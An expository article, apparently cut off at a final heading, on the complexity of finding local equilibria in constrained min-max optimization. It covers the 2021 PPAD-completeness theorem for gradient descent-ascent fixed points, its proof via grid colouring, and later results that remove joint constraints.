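# Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis on the Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization

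## Min-max problems, local equilibria and the class PPAD

Constantinos Daskalakis, a computer scientist at MIT, showed with Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou that computing a Nash equilibrium of a game is complete for the complexity class PPAD, so there is probably no fast algorithm for it. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), presented at the STOC conference in 2021, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis studied a related problem. They asked how hard it is to find even an approximate, local equilibrium when one player tries to minimize a smooth function and the other tries to maximize it.

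A min-max problem consists of an objective function f(x, y), where x and y are lists of numbers, and a set of allowed, or feasible, pairs (x, y). The problem can be described as a game in which one player, the minimizer, chooses x to make f small, and the other, the maximizer, chooses y to make f large. A player's move is a change to that player's list. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), x holds the weights of a neural network that produces artificial images, and y holds the weights of a second network trained to tell them from real ones. In adversarial training, x holds the weights of a classifier, and y holds the small distortions that an attacker adds to its inputs to cause mistakes.

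The natural solution is a global equilibrium, a feasible pair (x\*, y\*) at which neither player gains by changing its own variable alone:

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for all feasible moves x and y.

### When a global equilibrium exists

The easy case is the convex-concave one, where f curves upward like a bowl in x when y is held fixed, and downward like a dome in y when x is held fixed. John von Neumann's minimax theorem and its later extensions guarantee an equilibrium for such functions on a closed, bounded, convex set. Finding it is easy because a bowl lies above all its tangents, so the slope at the current point limits what the minimizer could gain anywhere in the feasible set, and likewise for the maximizer. A point where neither player can improve by a small step is therefore an equilibrium. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni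 and colleagues, 2026) cites methods that come within ε of the optimum after a number of evaluations polynomial in the dimension d and in log(1/ε), so even very high accuracy takes a manageable number of evaluations.

Objectives built from neural networks are usually neither convex in x nor concave in y. Before the 2021 paper, Daskalakis told Communications of the ACM that "we have little idea what is happening" in this case.

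A min-max problem may have no equilibrium. Suppose the minimizer chooses x and the maximizer chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and f(x, y) = (x − y)². Then one player can always gain by moving. If x and y differ, the minimizer gains by moving to y. If they are equal, the maximizer gains by moving to the farther end of the interval, which is at least 1/2 away, so f rises by at least 1/4.

An approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε, exists only if ε is large. The minimizer can always bring f down to 0, so (x − y)² must be at most ε. The maximizer can always bring f up to at least 1/4, so (x − y)² must be at least 1/4 − ε. Both hold only if ε is at least 1/8, which is large for a function that never exceeds 1. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, for general objectives, even deciding whether an approximate global equilibrium exists is NP-hard.

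### Local equilibria

They therefore worked with a weaker target. A feasible pair (x\*, y\*) is an (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium if

- f(x\*, y\*) < f(x, y\*) + ε for every feasible x within distance δ of x\*, and
- f(x\*, y\*) > f(x\*, y) − ε for every feasible y within distance δ of y\*.

This means that neither player can gain ε or more by a feasible move of length at most δ. For the earlier example (x − y)², with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.09, the point (0.5, 0.5) satisfies this condition. The function is 0 there, so the minimizer can't gain anything, and the maximizer can gain at most 0.09² = 0.0081, by moving to 0.41 or 0.59. The point (0.5, 0.7) fails because the minimizer can move to 0.59 and reduce the function from 0.04 to 0.0121, a gain of 0.0279, which is more than ε.

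How much δ matters depends on how steep and curved f is, which two constants measure. A function is G-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most G times the distance moved. It is L-smooth if its gradient, the vector of its slopes, changes by at most L times the distance moved. For (x − y)² on the unit square, G is about 2.83 and L is 4.

If δ is below ε/G, about 0.007 in the example, no move that short can change f by ε, so every feasible point is trivially an equilibrium. If δ is comparable to the width of the feasible set, the definition becomes the global one, and a solution may not exist. Daskalakis and colleagues focus on what they call the local regime, δ < √(2ε/L), which in the example means δ < 0.1. Around a point where the gradient is zero, an L-smooth function changes by at most Lδ²/2 within distance δ, which is less than ε exactly when δ is below this bound. Any such point is therefore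 a local equilibrium. A bounded set may not contain a point of zero gradient, however, so the proof that an equilibrium always exists in this regime uses an algorithm instead.

### Gradient descent-ascent

The algorithm is gradient descent-ascent (GDA), the most direct way to attack a min-max problem. In each round x takes a step down the gradient of f and y takes a step up it. If a step leads out of the feasible set, GDA projects back, which means that it moves to the nearest feasible point. With Π for the projection and a step size of 1, the map is

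(x, y) → (Π(x − ∇ₓf(x, y)), Π(y + ∇ᵧf(x, y))).

A fixed point is a pair that the map leaves unchanged, and an α-approximate fixed point is one that it moves by less than α. For (x − y)², the map sends (x, y) to (2y − x, 3y − 2x), with each coordinate clipped to [0, 1]. Applying the map repeatedly takes (0.5, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.8), then (0.9, 1), then (1, 1), where it stays. The fixed points are exactly the pairs with x = y.

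GDA always has a fixed point on a closed, bounded, convex set. This follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, because the GDA map is continuous and (if the projection acts on the pair as a whole) sends the set into itself. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, in the local regime, finding an approximate fixed point of GDA is equivalent to finding a local min-max equilibrium. An efficient method for one yields an efficient method for the other, once the tolerances are adjusted.

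GDA can fail to reach a fixed point even when one exists. For example, the only fixed point of f(x, y) = (x − 0.5)(y − 0.5) on the unit square is the centre. Starting from (0.6, 0.5) with step size 1, GDA spirals outward until it hits the boundary, then cycles forever through the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. Other methods solve this problem easily because the function is linear in each variable and hence convex-concave. GDA's failure is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard. Proving hardness requires ruling out every efficient algorithm, including those not yet discovered.

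### Joint and product constraints

The shape of the feasible set matters a great deal. Under product constraints, each player chooses from a fixed set. The simplest case is the unit square, where x can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of y, and vice versa. Under joint constraints, often called coupled constraints, each player's options depend on the other's choice. For example, if x and y must also differ by at most 0.1 on the unit square, then when y is 0.5 the minimizer can only choose x between 0.4 and 0.6.

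This rule alone changes which points are approximate equilibria in the (x − y)² game. On the narrow band around the diagonal, f never exceeds 0.01, so neither player can gain 0.02, and every feasible pair is an approximate equilibrium even in the global sense. On the full square, no approximate global equilibrium exists for any ε below 1/8.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, order min-max problems by the generality of their constraints, from product constraints to jointly convex constraints to what they confusingly call "independent constraints". In this last category, each player has a separate constraint that, unlike a product constraint, may depend on the other player's position.

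### PPAD and the end of a line

The usual way to show that a problem is hard is to prove it NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This method almost certainly fails for a problem that always has a solution. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, presents an argument for this that goes back to Nimrod Megiddo. Suppose one could translate any logical formula into a game so that every equilibrium of the game shows whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. An equilibrium would then be a short, checkable proof that a formula is unsatisfiable, and every unsatisfiable formula would have one. This would make the class NP equal to co-NP, its counterpart for "no" answers, which complexity theorists consider nearly as unlikely as P = NP.

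Papadimitriou introduced PPAD in the 1990s for problems of this kind. Its defining problem is End-of-A-Line. The input is two circuits, S for successor and P for predecessor, each of which maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings. They define a directed graph whose vertices are all 2ⁿ strings. An arrow runs from v to w when S(v) = w and P(w) = v, so each vertex has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The graph therefore consists only of paths, closed loops and isolated vertices. The all-zeros string is the start of a path, and the task is to find any other vertex where a path starts or ends.

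With n = 3 there are eight vertices. If the arrows are 000 → 101 → 011 and 100 → 111, then 011, 100 and 111 are all correct answers. A correct answer always exists, because the graph is finite and the path from the all-zeros string must end if it never revisits a vertex. It can't revisit one, because then either that vertex would have two incoming arrows or the starting vertex would have one, and neither is allowed.

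This proof does not give a quick way to find the answer. One can follow the path or check the strings one by one, as Goldberg notes, but either may take a number of steps exponential in n. With n = 300, the graph has about 10⁹⁰ vertices, yet the circuits that describe it may fit on a few pages. These circuits immediately compute the neighbours of any given vertex, but there is no obvious way to tell from them where the path goes. A faster method would have to find some structure in the circuits, and since the circuits are arbitrary, it is hard to see what that structure could be.

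PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-A-Line in polynomial time. A reduction quickly translates each instance of one problem into an instance of the other, and any solution back. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-A-Line reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Computing approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete even in two dimensions. Brouwer's theorem applies to the GDA map, so finding its fixed points is in PPAD. The 2021 paper had to settle whether this special case is as hard as the general one.

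Daskalakis had already answered a question of the same form with Goldberg and Papadimitriou. Their paper, *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with three players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended this to two players. The proof for three players starts from a Brouwer map on a cube. It represents the coordinates of a point by the probabilities in the players' mixed strategies and uses small auxiliary games to do arithmetic on them, so that the equilibria of the combined game correspond to fixed points of the map. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou concluded that if a laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market probably can't either.

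That result did not settle the complexity of min-max problems. In the two-player games that Chen and Deng showed to be hard, the players' interests need not be opposed. When the interests are strictly opposed and the players mix over a finite list of strategies, the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, and an equilibrium can be found quickly by linear programming. In the min-max problems of the 2021 paper, the players' interests are still strictly opposed, but the objective need not be convex-concave.

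### What PPAD-hardness is worth

PPAD-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if PPAD differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that it does. If P equalled NP, every problem in PPAD would have a fast algorithm too, so the assumption that PPAD is hard is at least as strong as the assumption that P differs from NP. Goldberg conceded in 2011 that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence that a problem is hard than NP-hardness is.

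The evidence has improved since then, mostly thanks to cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists several proofs that PPAD is hard if certain cryptographic problems are. One of them assumes that recovering a secret from noisy linear equations takes close to exponential time. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) proves without such assumptions that PPAD is hard, even for typical instances, in an idealized setting where everyone can consult a truly random function. Real programs have no such function, and whether a standard cryptographic assumption can replace it is still open. No one has derived the hardness of PPAD from only the most basic assumption in cryptography, that one-way functions exist. A fast algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem would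 therefore be very surprising, though somewhat less so than one for an NP-complete problem.

A smaller class, CLS, contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS. PLS is the class of searches for a local optimum in which every step improves a score. John Fearnley and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) that finding a point where gradient descent stops on a bounded domain is complete for CLS.

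### Reading the code and querying the function

All these classes concern algorithms that receive a full description of the problem, which for a min-max problem is the code that computes f and its gradient. Researchers call this white-box access. In the query model, or black-box model, an algorithm can only submit a point and receive the value and gradient of f there. Gradient methods, including GDA, work this way.

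A query lower bound shows that every algorithm of this kind must query f at many points, however much it computes between queries. Such a bound needs no unproved assumption like PPAD ≠ P, because f could still take different values at the points the algorithm has not queried. But the bound does not apply to an algorithm that reads the code. An algorithm can also make few queries and still take a long time to run. Bernasconi and colleagues point to a method of Chen, Li and Yannakakis for maps that shrink all distances, which finds a fixed point with few queries but needs a great deal of computation between them.

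For ordinary minimization of a smooth function, projected gradient descent finds an ε-approximate stopping point in O(1/ε²) queries, whatever the dimension. This is practical for two or three decimal places of accuracy but infeasible for a hundred. The CLS-completeness of gradient descent concerns these very high accuracies.

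## The 2021 theorem and how it is proved

The difficulty of finding a local equilibrium depends on δ, the maximum length of the moves that the equilibrium must withstand. Daskalakis and colleagues compared min-max problems with ordinary minimization, where a local minimum is a point from which no feasible move of length at most δ lowers f by ε or more.

| Size of δ | Local min-max equilibrium | Local minimum |
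|---|---|---|
| Below ε/G | Every feasible point is one | Every feasible point is one |
| Below √(2ε/L) | Always exists; finding one is in PPAD, and PPAD-hard once δ is at least √(ε/L) | Gradient descent finds one in O(BL/ε) steps if f stays between −B and B |
| About the diameter of the feasible set | May not exist; deciding whether one does is NP-hard | Always exists; finding one is NP-hard |

The middle row contains the 2021 theorem that, in the local regime, finding an equilibrium under joint linear constraints is PPAD-complete. The hardness holds even when 1/ε, G and L are only polynomial in the dimension d. So unless PPAD equals P, no algorithm can run in time polynomial in d, G, L and 1/ε. This excludes even algorithms whose running time grows by a constant factor with each further decimal place of accuracy, as gradient descent's does in minimization.

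### NP-hardness for large δ

The proof for large δ uses the game (x − y)², which has no equilibrium, as a building block. It starts from a logical formula in which each clause has at most three variables and each variable occurs in at most three clauses. For every variable the minimizer chooses a number xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. For every clause j the minimizer also chooses a number wⱼ and the maximizer a number zⱼ. The objective is

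f = Σⱼ Pⱼ(x)(wⱼ − zⱼ)²,

where Pⱼ is a product that equals 0 when x makes clause j true. For the clause "A or not B", for example, it is (1 − a)b.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the minimizer can choose it. Every Pⱼ is then 0, so f is 0 whatever the other numbers are, and neither player can gain. Conversely, at any point one of the players can gain at least Pⱼ/16 by changing wⱼ or zⱼ. At an equilibrium with ε = 1/384, every Pⱼ is therefore at most 1/24. If each variable is set to true with probability xᵢ, independently of the others, each clause fails with probability at most 1/24. Since each clause also shares variables with at most six others, the Lovász local lemma guarantees that some assignment satisfies all the clauses. An equilibrium thus exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The players choose from a cube, so the construction needs no joint constraints.

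### Why the local problem is in PPAD

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point of the GDA map that projects the pair (x, y) jointly. Daskalakis and colleagues show that this map stretches distances by a factor of at most L + 1, so finding an approximate fixed point of it is in PPAD. They then show that such a point is also nearly fixed when each player projects separately with the other player's variable held constant.

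Suppose GDA moves a pair by less than α. Then a player who moves by at most δ can gain at most (G + δ + α)α from the slope of f and at most Lδ²/2 from its curvature. The pair is an equilibrium if these two amounts sum to at most ε. A positive α that satisfies this condition exists exactly when δ is below √(2ε/L), which is where the local regime ends. In the earlier example, (x − y)² with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.09, the curvature term is 0.0162. This leaves 0.0038 for the slope term, so α can be at most about 0.0013.

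In the other direction, an equilibrium with δ = √(ε/L) is a fixed point to within (5L + 2)δ. So if fixed points are hard to find, equilibria at this δ are too. The same holds for any larger δ, because the equilibrium condition then covers more moves.

In 2024, Bernasconi and colleagues pointed out a technicality missing from this argument. A problem belongs to PPAD only if a computer can check its solutions quickly. Checking an arbitrary candidate equilibrium means ruling out every profitable move within distance δ, which is co-NP-hard in general, whereas checking a fixed point takes only one gradient and one projection. The equivalence guarantees that some equilibria, but not necessarily all, are easy to check. Bernasconi and colleagues think this affects the theorem little, if at all, but they and others now state their results for GDA fixed points.

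### Colouring a grid

The hardness proof reduces finding Brouwer fixed points to a colouring puzzle, which Daskalakis and colleagues call BiSperner and later papers call StrongSperner, and then reduces that puzzle to finding GDA fixed points. The puzzle uses an N by N grid of points on the unit square. Each point has two colours, one chosen from 1⁺ and 1⁻ and the other from 2⁺ and 2⁻. Points on the left edge have 1⁺ and points on the right edge have 1⁻, while points on the bottom edge have 2⁺ and points on the top edge have 2⁻. The task is to find a cell whose corners together have all four colours, and at least one such cell always exists.

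The colours represent the directions in which a continuous map of the square into itself moves each point. A point gets 1⁺ if it moves right, 1⁻ if it moves left, 2⁺ if it moves up and 2⁻ if it moves down. This colouring satisfies the rules for the edges because the map cannot move a point out of the square. In a cell with all four colours, the horizontal and vertical displacements both change sign. If the cell is small enough, both displacements are close to zero throughout it, so every point in it is an approximate fixed point. Finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-hard even in two dimensions, so BiSperner is PPAD-hard too.

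Earlier proofs of PPAD-hardness mostly used Sperner's lemma, in which each point of a two-dimensional grid has one of three colours. BiSperner instead gives each coordinate its own direction at every point, as a gradient does.

### An objective that pushes both players the same way

The next step turns the colouring into a min-max problem with four variables. Both x = (x₁, x₂) and y = (y₁, y₂) are points of the unit square, and the objective is

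f(x, y) = α₁(x)(y₁ − x₁) + α₂(x)(y₂ − x₂).

When x is a grid point, α₁ is +1 if its first colour is 1⁺ and −1 if it is 1⁻, and α₂ depends on the second colour in the same way. At a point coloured 1⁻ and 2⁺, f is (x₁ − y₁) + (y₂ − x₂). The minimizer gains by decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂, and the maximizer gains by decreasing y₁ and increasing y₂. Both players therefore move left and up, the direction the colours indicate. They move the same way because their goals are opposed and x and y enter f with opposite signs.

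Between grid points, α₁ and α₂ are weighted averages of their values at the corners of the cell. The weights come from the function S(t) = 3t² − 2t³, which rises from 0 to 1 as t does. If x lies a fraction t of the way across the cell, the right-hand corners get a total weight of S(t) and the left-hand corners get 1 − S(t). The same rule divides the weight between top and bottom. Because the slope of S is 0 at t = 0 and t = 1, the gradient of f does not jump at the borders between cells. With linear weights, f would still be continuous, but its gradient would jump there.

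Now consider a cell that lacks the colour 1⁺. All four corners have 1⁻, so α₁ is −1 throughout the cell, and the slopes of f in the first coordinates are

∂f/∂y₁ = −1 and ∂f/∂x₁ = 1 + (y₂ − x₂) · ∂α₂/∂x₁.

The last term is an interpolation error, which arises because changing x₁ also changes the weights inside α₂. As long as this error stays below 1 in absolute value, both players gain by moving left, and the cell can contain a fixed point only if something blocks them both.

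### The joint constraint in numbers

To keep the error small, Daskalakis and colleagues require |xᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ Δ for i = 1 and 2. The slope of S never exceeds 3/2, so the error is at most 6|x₂ − y₂|/h, where h is the width of a cell. They set Δ = h/12. On an 8 by 8 grid, h is 1/7 and Δ is 1/84, so the error is at most 6 × 7/84 = 0.5, against a signal of 1. Without the constraint, x₂ and y₂ could differ by as much as 1, and the bound would rise to 42.

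This bound is not tight, but f does have false solutions without the constraint. One occurs in the cell between 2/7 and 3/7 in both directions when all four corners have the colour 1⁻, the two on the left also have 2⁻, and the two on the right also have 2⁺. It has x at the centre of the cell, (5/14, 5/14), and y at (0, 13/42). There α₂ is 0, its slope in x₁ is 21, and y₂ − x₂ is −1/21, so the error is exactly −1 and cancels the signal. The slopes of f in x₂ and y₂ are also 0, and y₁ cannot fall below 0, so GDA does not move the pair, even though no corner of the cell is coloured 1⁺. The joint constraint excludes this pair because y₁ is 5/14 away from x₁.

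The constraint also creates new boundaries where a player could get stuck. In a cell without 1⁺, the constraint stops x₁ from moving left only if x₁ is already Δ to the left of y₁. But then y₁ can still move left, and the maximizer gains by doing so. The left edge of the square can't stop x₁ either, because every cell along it has corners coloured 1⁺. The same reasoning, with a small margin, covers approximate fixed points of accuracy Δ/3, and by symmetry it covers the other three colours. At every such fixed point, x therefore lies in a cell with all four colours, so a fast algorithm for finding GDA fixed points would also solve BiSperner quickly.

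This f is linear, and therefore concave, in y, and for such functions a reasonable number of queries suffices under product constraints. Bernasconi and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the hardness of the construction depends on the joint constraints. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves PPAD-hardness without joint constraints.

### From four variables to many

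With four variables, the proof shows hardness only at extremely fine accuracy. A grid with 8 points per side has 49 cells, few enough to check them all. More generally, exhaustive search takes time polynomial in G, L and 1/α, where α is the accuracy. BiSperner becomes hard when a small circuit computes the colours of a grid with 2ⁿ points per side. For n = 100, the accuracy Δ/3 is about 2 × 10⁻³². The four-dimensional result therefore rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy, but it does not apply when three digits are enough. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) prove CLS-hardness, rather than PPAD-hardness, at similarly fine accuracy with one variable per player.

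Daskalakis and colleagues use a coarse grid in many dimensions to prove hardness at moderate accuracy. The grid has only polynomially many points per side, but its number of cells is exponential in d, the number of variables each player has. Each grid point has d of 2d colours, and the task is to find a cell whose corners together have all 2d. The proof starts from Aviad Rubinstein's theorem that finding Brouwer fixed points in high dimension is PPAD-complete even at constant accuracy.

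The interpolation is now much harder. A cell has 2ᵈ corners, more than 10¹⁵ for d = 50, and a rule that gives weight to all of them takes too long to compute. The usual remedy is to cut each cell into simplices (higher-dimensional triangles), which have only d + 1 corners each. But the standard interpolation on simplices produces a gradient that jumps where two simplices meet.

Daskalakis and colleagues constructed weights that avoid both problems. They pick two opposite corners of each cell, a source and a target, and measure the point's position in each coordinate as a fraction of the way from source to target. Suppose that in three dimensions the fractions are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Only four of the eight corners then receive any weight: the source, the corner reached by switching the first coordinate to its target value, the one reached by also switching the second, and the target. The coordinates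 are switched in decreasing order of their fractions. When two fractions become equal, the order is about to change, and the weight of the corner about to drop out must fall smoothly to zero. That weight therefore contains a step function of the difference between the two fractions, and all the function's derivatives vanish at 0. Neighbouring cells are mirror images of each other, so their weights agree on the faces they share.

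The resulting f has G of order d¹⁵/h and L of order d²⁷/h², and the constraint keeps xᵢ and yᵢ within about h/d¹⁴ of each other. These are polynomials in d, as the theorem requires, but for d = 100 the factor d¹⁴ is already 10²⁸. Bernasconi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the proof shows hardness only when δ is larger than the trivial threshold ε/G by a factor of order d³⁰. The 2021 theorem therefore describes how the difficulty grows with d, and its constants give little information about any particular problem of moderate size.

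### The query lower bound

The reduction uses the colouring only by looking up the colours of individual grid points, so it also works in the query model. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis showed in 1989 that finding a Brouwer fixed point can require exponentially many evaluations of the map, at least 2ᵈ in the form that Daskalakis and colleagues use. One evaluation of the map gives the colours of one grid point, and the colours of d + 1 grid points determine the value and gradient of f at any pair (x, y), because only those points have weight there. An algorithm that needed fewer than 2ᵈ/(d + 1) queries to f would violate the bound for Brouwer fixed points. With 100 variables per player, the bound on queries to f is about 10²⁸.

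In general, the lower bound on the number of queries is exponential in at least one of 1/ε, G, L and d. It is exponential in d even when the other three are polynomial in d. It can't be exponential in each of the four separately, because when d is fixed, the number of queries exhaustive search needs is not exponential in the other three.

### Why the proof fails for minimization

Projected gradient descent with step size 1/L lowers f by at least L/2 times the square of the distance it moves. If f stays between −B and B, it can fall by at most 2B in total, so the squared distances add up to at most 4B/L. The algorithm must therefore soon take a short step, and a sufficiently short step means it has reached an approximate local minimum.

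In a min-max problem, the range of f doesn't limit the number of moves, because the maximizer's moves raise f again. In the earlier example (x − 0.5)(y − 0.5), the players can take turns moving from corner to corner of the square and return to where they started. The value of f alternates between 0.25 and −0.25, and each of the four moves gains 0.5 for the player who makes it. If both players wanted to minimize f, they could never complete this loop, because every move would lower f.

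Daskalakis and colleagues offer this difference as the intuition behind their theorem. A hard instance needs very long paths of improving moves, and its code must compute f at any point from nearby information, which doesn't include the point's position along the path. In minimization, f keeps falling along the path, so its value reveals how far along a point is, whereas in a min-max problem the same few values can recur along the whole path.

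They also identify the step of the proof that fails when both players minimize. For gradient descent to push x and y in the same direction, f would have to contain the sums xᵢ + yᵢ instead of the differences. The interpolation error would then be proportional to x₂ + y₂, which the joint constraint does not keep small, and it could overwhelm the signal. Shifting the sums and requiring xᵢ + yᵢ to stay within Δ of 1 would make them small, but the proof would still fail. If both players moved right, the boundary xᵢ + yᵢ = 1 + Δ would stop them both, whatever the colours of the cell.

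## Later proofs and the removal of joint constraints

The objective in the 2021 proof, f(x, y) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x)(yᵢ − xᵢ), is not hard under product constraints because it is linear in y. If y can be any point of the cube, the maximizer's best reply to x is to set yᵢ to 1 where αᵢ(x) is positive and to 0 where it is negative. The problem then reduces to minimizing Φ(x), the value of f after the best reply, which depends only on x. Methods built on this idea find a local equilibrium in time polynomial in d and 1/ε for any smooth f that is concave in y.

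The idea fails under joint constraints because changing x also changes which y the maximizer may choose. The slope of Φ includes the effect of that change, but the equilibrium condition holds y fixed. The 2021 theorem therefore left open whether min-max problems are hard when neither player's choice restricts the other's, as in a GAN.

Daskalakis and colleagues did prove one further result on the plain cube, but for a different target. They showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether f has a point where its gradient nearly vanishes, even at constant accuracy. A zero gradient is the same condition whether the second player wants to raise f or to lower it, so this applies to minimization too. It also has little bearing on local solutions. For example, f(x) = x on [0, 1] has no point of zero gradient, yet 0 is plainly its minimum. (Later papers use "stationary point" for fixed points of GDA,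 which always exist.)

### An open problem

The 2021 theorem, which Bernasconi and colleagues called a "landmark result" in their 2024 paper, left open the case of product constraints. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* cites five papers that had raised this question by 2025.

In *Open Problems in Optimization*, a column for the newsletter of SIAM's optimization group, Diakonikolas (2025) asked whether the number of queries must grow exponentially with the dimension under product constraints. The exponential lower bounds for Brouwer fixed points do not carry over, because not every map is the GDA map of some function f. Diakonikolas wrote that an answer "seems within reach", and one appeared five months later.

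### A proof by variational inequalities

The route to it began with a simpler proof of the 2021 theorem. Bernasconi and colleagues replaced the coloured grid with a variational inequality. Given a vector field F on a convex set Q, the task is to find a point z in Q such that

F(z)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0 for every z′ in Q.

At a solution z, a particle pushed in the direction −F(z) can't move any further that way without leaving Q. When F is the gradient of a function, the solutions are the points where gradient descent stops. But F can be any field, including one that rotates.

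Every GDA fixed point solves such an inequality, for the field that combines the slope of f in x with minus its slope in y. For the earlier example (x − 0.5)(y − 0.5), this field is (y − 0.5, 0.5 − x), which circles the centre of the square. No gradient field can do that. To prove hardness one needs the converse, a way to turn any given F into a function f. The 2024 proof uses

f(x, y) = (x − y)·F(x).

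The maximizer moves along the gradient in y, which is −F(x). The minimizer moves along −F(x) − J(x)ᵀ(x − y), where J is the Jacobian of F. If a joint constraint keeps x and y close, the last term is small and both players move approximately along −F(x), so an equilibrium gives an approximate solution of the inequality.

The 2021 objective has the same form, with F = −α. Its field comes from colours that can flip between neighbouring grid points, so F is very steep and the constraint must be very tight. The 2024 proof uses a field F(z) = Dz + c with constant slopes. Solving the inequality is PPAD-hard even for such fields, by a reduction from many-player games in which each player plays a separate game with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. If every player has two actions, the advantage of one action over the other is a linear function of the neighbours' probabilities, which gives the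 linear field.

With this field, f is a polynomial, quadratic in x and linear in y, and no interpolation is needed. Hardness now begins when δ is about √d times the trivial threshold ε/G, compared with d³⁰ times in 2021. For d = 100, ignoring constants, the factor falls from 10⁶⁰ to 10. Bernasconi and colleagues left the remaining factor of √d open for ordinary distance, but closed the gap for a version of the fixed-point problem that measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate.

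They also showed what constraints alone can do. Suppose that a constraint forces y to equal x while x remains free. Then even f = x·F(y), which is linear in each player's variables, is PPAD-hard. Once one includes the 2026 theorem, the dependence on constraints looks like this:

| Objective | Product constraints | Joint constraints | A separate constraint for each player, which may depend on the other |
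|---|---|---|---|
| Convex in x, concave in y | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
| Nonconvex in x, concave in y | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Nonconvex-nonconcave | PPAD-complete (2026) | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

### Why payoffs can't replace the constraint

In games where the players' interests are not opposed, payoffs can replace the joint constraint. To encode a fixed point of a map T, one rewards the first player for choosing x close to T(y) and the second for choosing y close to x. At an equilibrium, y = x and x = T(x). This fails in a zero-sum game because the first player loses whatever the second gains by moving y closer to x, and so has a reason to move x away from y.

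Adding a large multiple of (x − y)² to f does not help either. Take F(x) = x − 0.5 on [0, 1], whose inequality has the single solution 0.5, and let f = (x − y)F(x) + 100(x − y)². At x = 0.3 and y = 0.299, the slope in y is exactly 0 and the slope in x is 0.001, so GDA barely moves. The gap between x and y, though small, is enough for the added term to cancel F. This also happens near every other x inside the interval, so almost any point looks like a solution.

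In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, posted in February 2026, Martino Bernasconi and Matteo Castiglioni therefore used the distance between x and y to carry a signal and stopped trying to force the two together.

### PureCircuit

The signals come from PureCircuit, a problem that Argyrios Deligkas and colleagues introduced in 2022. The input is a circuit with loops, and the task is to give each node the value 0, 1 or ⊥ (read "garbage") so that every gate is satisfied. There are two kinds of gate:

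- NOR has two inputs and one output. If both inputs are 0, the output must be 1. If either input is 1, the output must be 0. Otherwise the output can be anything.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must copy it. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

For example, suppose a PURIFY gate has input w and outputs u and v, and a NOR gate has inputs u and v and output w. Then w cannot be 0, because u and v would be 0 and NOR would require w to be 1. It cannot be 1 either, because u and v would be 1 and NOR would require w to be 0. Setting w = ⊥, u = 0 and v = ⊥ satisfies both gates. Every circuit has a solution, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

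The 2026 theorem of Deligkas and colleagues drops the joint constraint, but its proof starts from StrongSperner, a colouring problem that Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis devised in their 2021 paper.

PureCircuit suits min-max problems because its gates tolerate large errors. An intermediate value counts as ⊥, and a NOR gate allows almost any output when its inputs are unclear.

### Guessing the noise

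For each node q of the circuit, Bernasconi and Castiglioni introduce n pairs of vectors, with xᵢ for the minimizer and yᵢ for the maximizer. Each vector has m coordinates between 0 and 1, where m is the number of variables in a hard variational inequality with a linear field F. The squared distance between xᵢ and yᵢ, summed over all n pairs, determines the node's value. The value is 0 if the sum is at most 3m, 1 if the sum is at least 3m + 1, and ⊥ in between.

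A smooth function s of the distances at a gate's inputs computes what the gate's output should be. With the minimizer choosing x, node q contributes to the objective

s·Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)·F(xᵢ) + Σᵢ Mᵢ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖².

The first sum is the 2024 construction, which is active only when the node should be 1. The second deals with an unwanted side effect. The distance at q also influences the signals of any gates that take q as an input, so both players have an incentive to distort it. This adds a noise term Δ to the slopes, and in copy i both players move along

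−sF(xᵢ) − 2(Mᵢ + Δ)(xᵢ − yᵢ),

apart from one small extra term for the minimizer. The players can't control Δ directly, and its size is not known in advance. The numbers Mᵢ are therefore guesses, evenly spaced from a large negative number to a large positive one. In a copy where Mᵢ is close to −Δ, the noise almost cancels.

This works only if the guesses reach −Δ, and adding copies to extend their range also adds noise. Where Mᵢ + Δ is large, the second term pushes both players in the same direction until they are nearly together, as in the (x − y)² game, where GDA went from (0.5, 0.6) to (1, 1). At an equilibrium, each coordinate gap is at most about 3m/|Mᵢ + Δ|. Because the guesses are evenly spaced, the gaps shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., and their sum grows only like log n. Such sums bound the noise, so it grows more slowly than the range of the guesses, which is proportional to n. With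 enough copies, many guesses therefore land within 1 of −Δ.

### Every equilibrium solves one of two hard problems

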